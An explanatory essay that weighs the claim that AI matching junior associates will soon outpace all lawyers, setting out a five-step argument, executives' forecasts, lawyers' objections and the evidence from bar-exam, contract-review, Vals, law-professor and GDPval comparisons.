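# Whether AI that matches junior lawyers will soon outpace all lawyers

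## The claim that AI will soon pass junior lawyers and then all lawyers

Since 2025, several AI executives and a smaller number of lawyers have predicted that AI will soon do legal work better than people do. They usually start with the junior associate, a salaried lawyer in roughly the first three years at a law firm, whose work a senior lawyer assigns and reviews. They argue that AI already does much of that work about as well as juniors do and keeps improving, while each year's new juniors start from about the same level as the last. AI should therefore overtake juniors and, soon afterwards, everyone above them. Other lawyers think this is plainly wrong, though their reasons differ widely, and some of them accept more of the argument than they appear to.

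### The law-firm ladder

A large commercial law firm has three main ranks: partners, senior associates and junior associates. Partners usually own the firm, share its profits and bring in most of its clients, while associates are employees. A junior associate researches points of law, sifts documents for the relevant ones (document review), reads a company's contracts before a client buys it (due diligence) and writes first drafts. A senior associate, typically with four or more years' experience, runs a matter from day to day, dividing the work among juniors, correcting it and passing the result to a partner. The partner decides the strategy and is responsible to the client for the advice. Many firms have an "up or out" policy, under which an associate who is passed over for promotion several times may have to leave. In England, solicitors work in firms of this kind, while barristers, who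 specialise in advocacy and written opinions, mostly work for themselves. The most distinguished barristers hold the rank of King's Counsel (KC).

The firm therefore has a few partners above many associates whose hours it bills to clients, a structure lawyers call the leverage model. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, observed in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that junior work has always served two purposes, billing and training. Juniors learn largely by drafting work and seeing how a more experienced lawyer rewrites it. *The Rotation System*, Cravath's account of its own practice, describes how the New York firm hires associates straight from law school or judicial clerkships, assigns each to a partner or a small group of partners, and later rotates them. In *If AI does the junior work* (2026), Ng, a partner at Ashurst Perkins Coie, worries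 that the work AI does increasingly well is also the work firms have traditionally used to train juniors. When a firm pays a junior to write a memo, it is thus also paying to train a lawyer who can later correct other people's memos.

### Models, agents, context windows and rubrics

The AI here is the large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are examples, and Harvey and CoCounsel are products for lawyers that run on such models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search and file editing. Given a folder of two hundred leases, an agent might open each one, enter the break clauses in a table, and reopen any lease where two clauses conflict.

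The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Anything outside it, such as last year's negotiation with the same client, has no effect on the answer unless a person or software adds it. A rubric is a list of separate criteria, written by experts, that graders use to mark a piece of work. For a memo on a late claim, one criterion might be that the memo gives the correct time limit, and another that it cites the statute that sets the limit. Rubrics make it possible to score legal work that two experienced readers might otherwise judge differently.

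### What it could mean to match a junior

The claim that AI matches a junior associate may mean only that it has reached task parity, where its output on a given task is rated as good as a human's on average. This is the most modest reading and the easiest to test. Researchers can give the same fifty research questions to a model and to several junior lawyers, have experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them, and compare the average scores.

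Equal reliability over a whole assignment is a stiffer requirement, because an average conceals how the failures fall. Suppose that a junior writes twenty adequate memos, while a model produces nineteen excellent ones and one that rests on a rule which does not exist. The average may well favour the model. Yet a supervisor who cannot tell which memo is the bad one has to check all twenty. The example is not fanciful. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyers split* (2026) reported that a High Court judge criticised the firm Pinsent Masons after a junior's AI-assisted research led it to cite a non-existent insolvency rule, and that Sullivan & Cromwell had to apologise to a New York court for citations that AI had invented. (Both firms had lawyers who could have caught the errors, so the cases count against the checking as well as against the tools.)

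The most demanding reading of the claim that AI matches junior lawyers is that it can do everything a firm employs a junior to do, including calling the other side about a missing schedule, remembering what the client disliked in the last draft, and eventually becoming a senior associate. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that the US Labor Department's catalogue of jobs contains no occupation whose tasks Claude handles in full.

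*‘I’d Rather Use AI Than Give Work To A Junior Lawyer’*, a November 2025 piece in Artificial Lawyer, reports remarks by an anonymous senior lawyer that show how easily these readings can be confused. The lawyer's firm had offered to hire another junior to help a very busy team, but the lawyer preferred to use AI. The lawyer reasoned that it was as good as a junior on a range of entry-level tasks and much faster. Even if both made the same number of mistakes, the AI's could be corrected in moments with a better prompt, without disappointing a young colleague. This is a claim of task parity, plus a point about how quickly mistakes can be corrected. It does not depend on the AI being reliable, since the lawyer expected errors and planned to fix them. And the AI fills the junior's role only if that role consists of the current workload. Richard Tromans, who wrote the piece, asked where a firm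 that hires fewer juniors will find its future partners.

### What it could mean to outpace lawyers

"Outpace" is at least as loose a word. It could mean that AI does better work than the median lawyer, which would matter a good deal commercially because most wills, leases and employment claims go to lawyers of about that ability. It could also mean that AI beats the best specialists, such as the tax partner or KC whom other lawyers consult when they are stuck.

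It is harder to picture AI outperforming a team of lawyers, because the team can use AI too. Difficult matters go to groups of lawyers who divide the work and check one another, and those lawyers now use AI. Fortune (2025) suggested that a first-year associate at a firm equipped with AI might more quickly perform tasks that once fell to someone with a few years' experience. A fair test would therefore compare an AI system working alone with a group of lawyers using the same system.

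Finally, AI might make human lawyers unnecessary, in that no client, court or regulator has any reason to involve one. That depends on more than how well AI performs. AI could write better opinions than any KC, and KCs could still keep their work if courts insisted that a qualified person appear and take responsibility. Lawyers could also lose a great deal of work to AI that outperforms none of them, if clients were content with a slightly worse contract at a hundredth of the price.

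### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting AI to overtake lawyers soon can now be put as follows.

1. AI matches junior associates on a range of legal tasks.
2. Its ability will keep rising at something like the recent rate.
3. The best lawyers are not far above juniors on the scale on which that ability is rising.
4. Once level with people, AI gains further from memory, context, speed and copying.
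5. So AI soon outpaces human professionals.

The first three premises amount to a small piece of arithmetic. Let *J* be the level of a junior associate, *B* the level of the best lawyer and *r* the amount by which AI ability rises each year, all on one scale. If AI stands at *J* today, the time it takes to draw level with the best lawyer is

*t* = (*B* − *J*) / *r*

and "soon" just means that *t* is small. Fast progress alone does not secure this, since the gap may be wide, and a narrow gap does not secure it either if progress stalls. That is why the argument requires both premise 2 and premise 3.

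The formula assumes that lawyers' ability can be measured on a single scale. Ranking juniors below senior associates and senior associates below KCs gives an order but no distances, so there is nothing to divide by *r*. Moreover, the best lawyers may excel at something juniors hardly do, such as judging whether a client should sue at all. A model could then keep improving at juniors' tasks indefinitely without approaching *B*.

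Premise 4, on memory, context, speed and copying, offers a second route to the conclusion. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, defines "powerful AI" partly by advantages that no person has. It could run as millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If such advantages are worth an amount *m* on the scale, the gap in skill left to close shrinks from *B* − *J* to *B* − *J* − *m*, and if *m* is as large as *B* − *J*, no further progress in skill is needed. But the size of *m* must depend on the work. A thousand copies of an AI as competent as a junior lawyer can read a million emails over a weekend, yet they might not be able to settle a point of tax law that defeats every junior individually.

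Whether the argument is valid depends on what "match" and "outpace" mean. If premise 1 asserts task parity, which most of the evidence for it concerns, then premises 1 to 3 validly support the conclusion that AI's output on those tasks will soon be better than the median lawyer's, and later better than the best specialist's. That would be a remarkable development. But for AI to outpace teams of lawyers, it would also have to match lawyers in reliability over whole assignments, because colleagues catch one another's mistakes. The case would also depend heavily on premise 4, because copying turns one model into something like a team.

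The conclusion that human lawyers will become unnecessary requires AI to fill their role. It also requires clients to trust the AI, courts and regulators to permit it to act, and somebody to answer for its errors, none of which is among the listed premises. An argument that moves from task parity to redundant lawyers changes the meaning of its terms partway through. The prediction of redundancy may still be true, but evidence for premise 1 does not yet support it.

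### Who has predicted what

Dario Amodei's best-known prediction, made in May 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), is that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. Law was among the fields he mentioned. He later told the BBC, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic CEO*, that AI suits document review at law firms because the work is repetitive yet every example is different. In neither case did he discuss partners or compare AI's ability with that of the best humans.

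In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one to two years away, though it could be much further. He defined it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks unaided. If the exponential trend continues, he wrote, it can't be more than a few years before AI is better than people at essentially everything. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his sentence forecasting that AI would be "more capable than everyone" in perhaps one to two years and would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five. Amodei gives the effect on jobs a longer timeline because he expects businesses to take time to adopt AI that already works.

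The essay also contains the closest statement of premises 1 to 3 by a leading developer. Amodei wrote that AI appears to be advancing "from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top", and that in coding it has gone from mediocre to strong to very strong. He added that developers find each model's weaknesses and train the next model on tasks that expose them, often closing the gap within months. The essay gives less support for the claim about law. Amodei described white-collar work in general as only starting to show the same progression, and the fields he listed as improving about as fast as coding include biology, finance and physics but not law. He also runs a company that sells the technology, and he cautioned that the trend might not continue.

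Amodei has been less consistent about what will happen to the jobs. He has gone from saying AI will "wipe out" jobs to saying it will "displace" and then "disrupt" them, and a job can be disrupted without disappearing. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he suggested that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent and that part will expand to fill their time. A month later he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, complained in an essay in TaxProf Blog's *Muller* that the original claim goes viral again every few months and that the one-to-five-year window always moves with it. The window closes in May 2030 if it is counted from May 2025.

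Predictions about jobs can be independent of predictions about ability. According to Fortune (2025), Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in mid-2025 that the number of white-collar workers would drop over the next two to five years even if AI progress stalled. His forecast therefore does not depend on premise 2. Similarly, McCrory's finding in July 2026 that AI had no significant effect on the US labour market is evidence about the timing of job losses, but not about how good the models are at law.

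In a *Financial Times* interview in February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that most of the tasks of people who sit at a computer, including lawyers, would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between February and August 2027. The headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) extended his claim about most tasks to all white-collar work, and much of the reaction was to that broader claim. Human-level performance means matching lawyers, so even if Suleyman's prediction comes true on time, the result will bear on premise 1 and not directly on the conclusion. Full automation is a more ambitious prediction, because it implies that AI will be reliable enough that a lawyer doesn't have to check every result. Suleyman based his predictions on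 the growth of computing power and, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, the change he saw already under way in software engineering. Both are reasons to think that models will improve, but neither is evidence about legal work in particular.

At Stanford Law School on 15 January 2026, Ethan Forrest, Anthropic's head of product legal, said that AI performs most tasks assigned to first- and second-year associates "better than most junior lawyers", as reported in The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic lawyers predict AI automation for junior attorney work* (2026). If he is right, AI has already passed juniors on those tasks. Forrest added that all the work in which juniors supply a senior lawyer with structured inputs is now a job for machines. The only figure the Anthropic speakers gave was much more modest. They said Claude saves their team an hour per lawyer per day on jobs such as tracking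 product launches and analysing spreadsheets. Their team is also an in-house department, and Forrest and his colleague Aparna Sridhar, the deputy general counsel, agreed that half of their work is middle management, not law.

The boldest comparison appears in Thomas's *AI will kill all the lawyers* (*The Spectator*, 16 December 2025). It was made by a senior English barrister in his mid-fifties who would not give his name and whom Thomas calls James. James had spent a day and a half writing a document for a complex civil appeal. He and others then removed the identifying details, gave the case to Grok Heavy, the premium version of Grok, and asked it to write the same document. After "some prompting", it produced one in 30 seconds that James judged much better than his own and equal to the work of "a truly great KC". He concluded that law is finished for almost everyone in it, and advised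 his niece against a legal career, saying it would not exist in ten years, or less.

If the judgement is sound, AI beat an experienced specialist at a specialist's task, which goes far beyond the claims about juniors. But the comparison covered only one document, and the judge knew who had produced each version. The 30 seconds exclude the time an expert spent prompting and steering the model, and Thomas does not record what material the model was given. This result is far from showing that the profession will end. James reached that conclusion by dismissing invented citations as temporary bugs and the wish for a human face in court as sentiment.

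A few months later, the legal blog Further or Alternatively (2026) ran a more open trial, publishing the date and the prompts. It put a question about a case then before the Court of Appeal to the free versions of several chatbots, including Grok. It reached the milder conclusion that one lawyer checking for glaring errors, with a decent AI doing the groundwork, would be far more efficient than a lawyer working alone. The blog expected AI to be writing most routine notes of that kind by the end of the year.

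Tom Martin, who teaches a class on generative AI and law at Suffolk University, supplied a map of the stages. Martin (2025), in *The AI Law Professor*, applied to legal practice a five-level scheme from a leaked OpenAI memo:

- Chatbots respond to prompts, and Martin likened them to a brilliant but unreliable first-year associate.
- Reasoners work through complex legal problems and may come to reason better than most associates.
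- Agents monitor deadlines, start filings and adapt a strategy without waiting for instructions.
- Innovators devise new legal theories.
- Organizations run a whole law firm, from winning the client to resolving the case, with no human involved.

In July 2025 Martin wrote that reasoners already existed and guessed that true agents were less than three years off, which means before mid-2028. He gave no date for innovators and suggested only in passing that the next decade's AI could run a firm. The scheme helps show how much lies between a good first-year associate and a firm without people. It is weak as a forecast because numbering the levels doesn't show that the steps between them are equal, or that AI will climb them in that order. For example, an AI agent may file documents on time and still be a mediocre lawyer.

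### Lawyers who reject the claim

Some lawyers, including people who handle AI drafts every day, reject premise 1. A senior associate in Legal Cheek's *Tighter deadlines, fewer billable hours and ‘supercharged’ imposter syndrome* (2026) described having a first-year check whether the sources in an entirely AI-drafted brief supported its contents. They did not, and the senior associate had to rewrite much of the brief. This lawyer said that only partners think AI is as good as an associate, and that they think so because associates spend hours making its output decent. The remark is anonymous, and another contributor to the same online discussion called AI "the new junior". But it could explain why well-placed people might believe premise 1 even if it were false, because they see the work after somebody has fixed it. Grading the model's drafts before anyone edits them would avoid this problem.

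Aldridge's *Barrister says that AI will ‘completely destroy’ the legal profession* quotes Julian Taylor, senior partner of Simmons & Simmons, who said in December 2025 that AI cannot replace a lawyer's duty and that advice requires rigorous human review to keep it defensible and free from invented material. His point about errors weakens as models make fewer of them, but his point about duty does not depend on how often models err.

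Robbie (2026) collected replies to Suleyman's prediction for an Australian legal newspaper in *‘Autocomplete on steroids’*. Ryan Solomons, a disputes partner, held that language models do not do what lawyers do, because they do not think and have no judgement of their own. This does not answer the five-step argument, which concerns the quality of the work and not the process behind it. One could also say that coding models lack thought and judgement, yet by Amodei's account some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand almost all their coding to them. Georgia Potgieter, a data and AI governance specialist at the insurer QBE, raised a stronger objection. She argued that legal outcomes depend on interpretation, incentives, personalities and politics, and that the records a model would have to learn from are inconsistent and full of imperfect human decisions. If so, progress could be slower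 in law than in coding, which is a reason to doubt premise 2 for law even if one accepts it for other fields. Potgieter nevertheless expected the "busywork" to vanish, along with the lawyers who can offer nothing else.

James Glissan, a solicitor, objected that courts ultimately require accountability from a person. He also reported that clients who use AI to solve their own legal problems often arrive with worse ones. Counsel, the magazine of the English Bar, similarly argued in reply to the *Spectator* article that the profession will not disappear until a machine can accept responsibility for what it produces. The argument from accountability is a good reply to the barrister's claim that lawyers are finished, but it does not count against the claim that AI will write better opinions than lawyers do. A critic who relies on it can consistently accept premises 1 to 4.

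The senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos seems to hold a position of this sort. Rozenberg, in *Lawyers to survive AI*, quotes him as saying that AI has noticeably improved the submissions of people who represent themselves. Vos also thinks lawyers must adapt quickly but will still be needed. Glinton (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI on the Legal Profession*, argues that the right question is how AI is already reshaping the structure of legal work, not whether it will replace lawyers.

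Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in a speech that Legal Cheek reported in December 2026 that routine research and document review develop professional judgement, so AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers. As AI improves, he said, some lawyers may have to train without it. This matters because *B* in the formula is not fixed. If firms give the juniors' work to AI and find no other way to train them, the best lawyers of the 2040s may be worse than today's, and the gap would then close partly because lawyers had become less skilled, as well as because AI had improved.

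## Tests that set AI against lawyers on the same questions

Researchers have now tested premise 1 several times in its most modest sense, task parity. Each result depends on the human baseline, the score of professionals on the same test, so it matters who those professionals were. The most famous early result, however, did not use professionals.

### The bar exam

Most US states license new lawyers partly on the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical drafting exercises into a score out of 400. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 trailed human candidates by about 17 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 on a simulated exam, around the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. That result does not by itself show that GPT-4 was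 better at law than nine in ten new lawyers.

The percentile, however, came from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people sit in February because they failed in July, and as a group they score well below other candidates. Eric Martínez recalculated GPT-4's rank in 2023 against more representative groups, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reproduces his figures:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
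|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time candidates | 62nd percentile | 79th | 42nd |

GPT-4's score is the same in every comparison, and only the group it is ranked against changes. It ranks lowest on the essays, which are the part of the exam most like the memos that juniors write. Even first-time candidates are too weak a comparison group for premise 1, since some of them fail. Excluding those who failed would lower GPT-4's rank further, because its score of 298 is a pass and everyone removed would have scored below it.

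*Caveat Lector* (2024) also warns that GPT-4 may have seen past exam questions and their answers in training, and that passing the exam once reveals little about how a model would handle a real client's problem. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* adds that the original study reported only GPT-4's best results. These objections are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old. But the same score fell from the 90th percentile to the 62nd when the comparison group changed, which is a good reason to check who the humans are in every later test.

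### Contract review against junior lawyers

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) compared six models with junior lawyers and with outsourced reviewers, whom companies hire to do routine legal work cheaply. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company. They took ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, disguised the parties, and gave the models and the human reviewers the same background and checklist of terms the client wanted. For each item, they had to decide whether the contract met the standard and identify the clause that determined the answer. Senior lawyers did the same exercise, and their majority view became the answer key.

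Martin and colleagues scored the results with the F-score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged issues that are real) and recall *R* (the share of real issues that get flagged):

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Reviewer | Spotting issues (*F*) | Locating clauses (*F*) | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 | $74.26 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 | $36.85 |
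| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| GPT-4 (32k version) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.1 | $1.24 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 2.1 | $0.02 |

The 1106 version of GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the juniors at spotting issues, by 0.871 to 0.860. It caught 91 per cent of the issues, compared with about 85 per cent for the juniors, but raised more false alarms. A supervisor might well prefer this, since striking out a false alarm is quicker than finding a clause that nobody flagged.

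The margin is too small to mean much. The answer key was a majority vote among senior lawyers who often differed, and who agreed with one another less than the juniors did. Martin and colleagues do not state how many juniors took part or whether they could use AI. The headline saving of 99.97 per cent comes from models that cost two cents a contract and spotted issues less well than the juniors. The version of GPT-4 that matched the juniors cost 25 cents a contract, still a saving of 99.7 per cent.

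The study supports only the claim that models from 2023 matched junior lawyers on one routine task. Martin and colleagues thought they had covered too little of a junior's work for a one-to-one comparison. Their result is still the most direct evidence for premise 1 among the comparisons described here.

### The Vals reports

The *Vals Legal AI Report* (*VLAIR*), published in two instalments by the model-testing company Vals AI, covers more tasks and uses more careful grading. Both instalments compared AI products with lawyers who worked without generative AI. The first, in February 2025, covered seven tasks. AI products beat the lawyers on four, all of which involved extracting, summarising or answering questions about information in documents. AI roughly matched the lawyers at building a chronology. The lawyers did better at redlining, which means marking up changes to a contract, and at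 research in company filings.

The second instalment, in October 2025, tested legal research. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith contributed 200 questions of the kind they meet in practice, with model answers and sources. ChatGPT and three specialist AI tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions. A US law firm supplied the lawyers. They were experienced in research for clients, but Vals AI does not give their seniority. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers blind, at least two to each answer. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 and presentation for 10.

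The lawyers scored 69 per cent and the AI products between 74 and 78. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT matched the specialist tools at 80 per cent, but it cited weaker sources. The average AI score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the 200 questions.

Vals AI also reported that AI's average margin was 31 points on the questions where it did better, and the lawyers' was 9 where they did. These margins are inconsistent with AI's overall lead, which was between 5 and 9 points. If AI had won three-quarters of the questions by 31 points and lost the rest by 9, it would have led by about 21 points overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9). Vals AI presumably calculated the margins in some other way. The overall scores, which show a modest lead for AI, are a safer guide.

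The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributed this to context, judgement and the difficulty of combining the laws of several jurisdictions. One question asked whether California law gives a right to cancel a deal, or to triple damages, "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers saw that "sponsor", a word a client would probably not have thought to explain, meant a financial sponsor and that the question was about selling securities. They scored 100 per cent. The AI products either took the question to be about real estate or missed the right provision, and scored between 3 and 80 per cent.

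The opposite happened with a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. The AI products scored between 80 and 100 per cent and the lawyers scored 18 per cent, because the lawyers gave the general position and barely mentioned the exceptions. Vals AI suggested that lawyers tend to write short, commercially focused answers and so lose marks for what they leave out. This is partly plausible, since a partner may want three lines rather than three paragraphs. But brevity does not excuse neglecting the exceptions here, because an association that lobbies for its members' financial interests is the sort of client who would ask this question, and it may fall within one of them.

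Another complaint is that vendors chose whether to take part. Vals AI, which has a customer relationship with at least one participant, let vendors withdraw before publication, and vendors that had signed up for research in the first study stayed out of the second. If the absent vendors expected to do badly, the published scores make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. That matters to a firm choosing a product, but much less to premise 1, which requires only one system that matches juniors, and ChatGPT was available to anyone.

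The format could also have lowered the AI products' scores. Each product had to answer a single prompt with no follow-up, and Vals AI counted a failure to respond as a zero. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack and Midpage returned no answer to seven questions between them. Even allowing for that, the lawyers' smaller number of zeros counts in their favour, and an average score doesn't show it. The number of zeros is more relevant than the average to whether AI can finish a whole assignment without a material error.

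### Contracts professors and their students' questions

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of two answers they preferred. This avoided the use of an answer key, which can penalise a good legal answer for differing from it. The researchers, led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School, recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who taught contracts from the same textbook. The professors submitted questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40: ten about particular cases or statutes, ten about doctrine, ten about invented facts and ten about policy.

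Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, each time choosing which of two answers they would rather give a student, without knowing who or what had written them. They could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning.

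The AI answers won about 75 per cent of their contests with professors' answers. The professors flagged 3.5 per cent of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12 per cent of their colleagues' answers. All 16 judges preferred AI overall, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56 per cent. The AI answers also won on all four kinds of question. Gemini won 77 per cent of contests on cases and statutes and 74 per cent on the invented facts, where a good answer has to apply a rule to a new situation, so recall of textbook law cannot account for the result.

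The weakest professor won 3 per cent of contests against the AI systems and the strongest won 51 per cent, a spread wide enough to matter for premise 3.

Polish alone does not seem to explain why the professors preferred AI answers. To limit its effect, Salinas and colleagues told the AI models to keep to the length of the professors' own sample answers, ideally about 90 words. They also measured seven surface features of each answer, including its length, readability and tone of confidence, and built a statistical model to predict the winner from those features alone. Longer answers tended to win, while answers rated more readable by a standard formula tended to lose. But AI answers won more often than their surface features predicted, and the gap was largest where those features gave them the lowest chance of winning.

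This is good evidence against the suspicion that the professors were rewarding length or smooth prose, but seven measurements can't capture everything about style that an experienced reader notices. The professors also agreed with one another more than a shared preference for AI answers would explain, which suggests that they were applying a common standard. That standard could include a taste for tidy writing.

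The professors' working conditions are a more serious problem. Salinas and colleagues asked them to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, and set no rule about using AI. The results barely changed when the researchers excluded answers on topics that professors did not teach or had needed to look up, but professors had written the remaining answers to the same three-minute target. Three minutes is roughly how long a student gets after class, and at least one professor did about as well as Gemini. However, a junior associate asked for a memo on the same point would have hours and a law library. The result is therefore strong evidence about quick explanations of settled contract law, but much weaker evidence about considered legal work.

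In *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, the education writer Wally Boston noted that a professor in a real conversation might ask a follow-up question to find out why the student is confused, which the study did not allow. He also noted that the panel was small. Of the 60 professors the researchers invited, 16 took part, and a larger share of them taught at the most prestigious schools than among all those invited. If anything, that should have made the human side stronger. Nyarko said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the team was not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

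The professors did their judging in August 2025, and Google and its rivals had released newer models by May 2026, the date of the paper. To include some of these, Salinas and colleagues had another model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge 42,652 further pairs. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the average professor, but it placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Using an AI judge needs some justification. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on a written exam for prospective members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o gave their papers between 85 and 90 points, considerably more than the human examiners had. But generous marking need not change a ranking if the judge is equally generous to everyone. Salinas and colleagues also checked their judge before using it and found that it agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the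 most typical professor did. The exact order of the newer models is doubtful, but their lead over the professors is probably real.

### GDPval and longer pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law. Professionals based the tasks on work they had done. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. A technology lawyer with more than 15 years' experience, who had been a partner at several large firms, found the legal tasks true to practice, with ambiguous facts and clients who had business aims as well as legal ones.

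The professionals had at least four years' experience in their occupation and averaged 14, and Patwardhan and colleagues assumed they worked unaided. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the model's product against the human's, without labels. A comparison took over an hour. This largely answers the complaint that the humans in such tests have too little time or reason to try.

In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly, with outright wins rising from 12.5 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o to 35.2 per cent for o3 and 39.0 per cent for GPT-5.

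Those figures cover all 44 occupations, and the evidence about lawyers is much thinner. The experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, only five per occupation. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, so a model's result for lawyers rests on 45 comparisons but only five pieces of legal work. One task that happened to suit a model could raise its score by 20 points. Patwardhan and colleagues also found large differences between occupations. Some were near parity, while in others every model did badly, so it is risky to apply the overall figure to law.

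LLM Reference's *GDPval* page, which collects published scores, lists 84.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a GDPval percentage can mean wins alone or wins plus ties. Counting wins plus ties, the best overall score rose from 47.6 to 84.9 per cent in well under a year. If lawyers' tasks followed roughly the same pattern, models would now match or beat an experienced lawyer's work on most tasks of this kind.

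The comparison with humans becomes harder to follow after that point. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score for the model. It quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, who reported a marked improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, but that compares one model with another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* adapts the GDPval tasks but also compares models with each other, so its ratings don't show how often a model beats a lawyer. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

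New models are not always better at these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the adapted test. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Astra would win about 44 per cent of contests between the two. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 against 45, so it may have been less thorough rather than less able.

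Appearance could also be swaying the graders here. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46 per cent of contests with PDFs and 48 per cent with slide decks, but only 14 per cent with plain text. GPT-5 won 22 per cent with plain text. Graders may have given credit for good formatting, or the plain-text tasks may have been different work from different occupations, as Patwardhan and colleagues cautioned. Separating the two explanations would require grading the same content in different formats, but the gap is large enough to mention when citing GDPval on legal writing.

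The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged that graders might have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and Grok's answers occasionally identified it by name. Graders who recognised a model could have marked it either up or down, so this adds uncertainty to the results without an obvious bias in either direction. Human graders agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time.

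GDPval's tasks are long, but the objection about artificial questions is strong here because the prompt supplies everything the professional needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* drew a similar distinction between well-defined projects and work that involves inferring what a client wants. Partners' instructions to juniors are often closer to the shortened prompts. But juniors struggle with such instructions too, and the experiment did not test people on the shortened prompts.

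Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time an expert would save by trying the model first. The expert reads the model's work and redoes the task from scratch if it is not good enough. If the model takes *M* minutes, checking takes *R*, the human takes *H*, and the model's work is good enough with probability *w*, the expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

An average task took a person 404 minutes, and checking the model's work took 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent. If the expert checks every output and redoes the tasks the model loses, the expected time is roughly 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times as fast as a person makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast, and most of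 that time is spent checking. The calculation leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that the expert fails to catch. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3 per cent of its failures catastrophic.

### The shortage of junior associates

Of these comparisons, only the 2024 contract-review study used lawyers whom the researchers called junior. The bar exam candidates were not yet lawyers, and the professors had left practice for teaching or never entered it. The lawyers in the October 2025 Vals study had experience of client research, and some may have been juniors, but nobody has said so. GDPval required at least four years' experience, which rules out junior associates.

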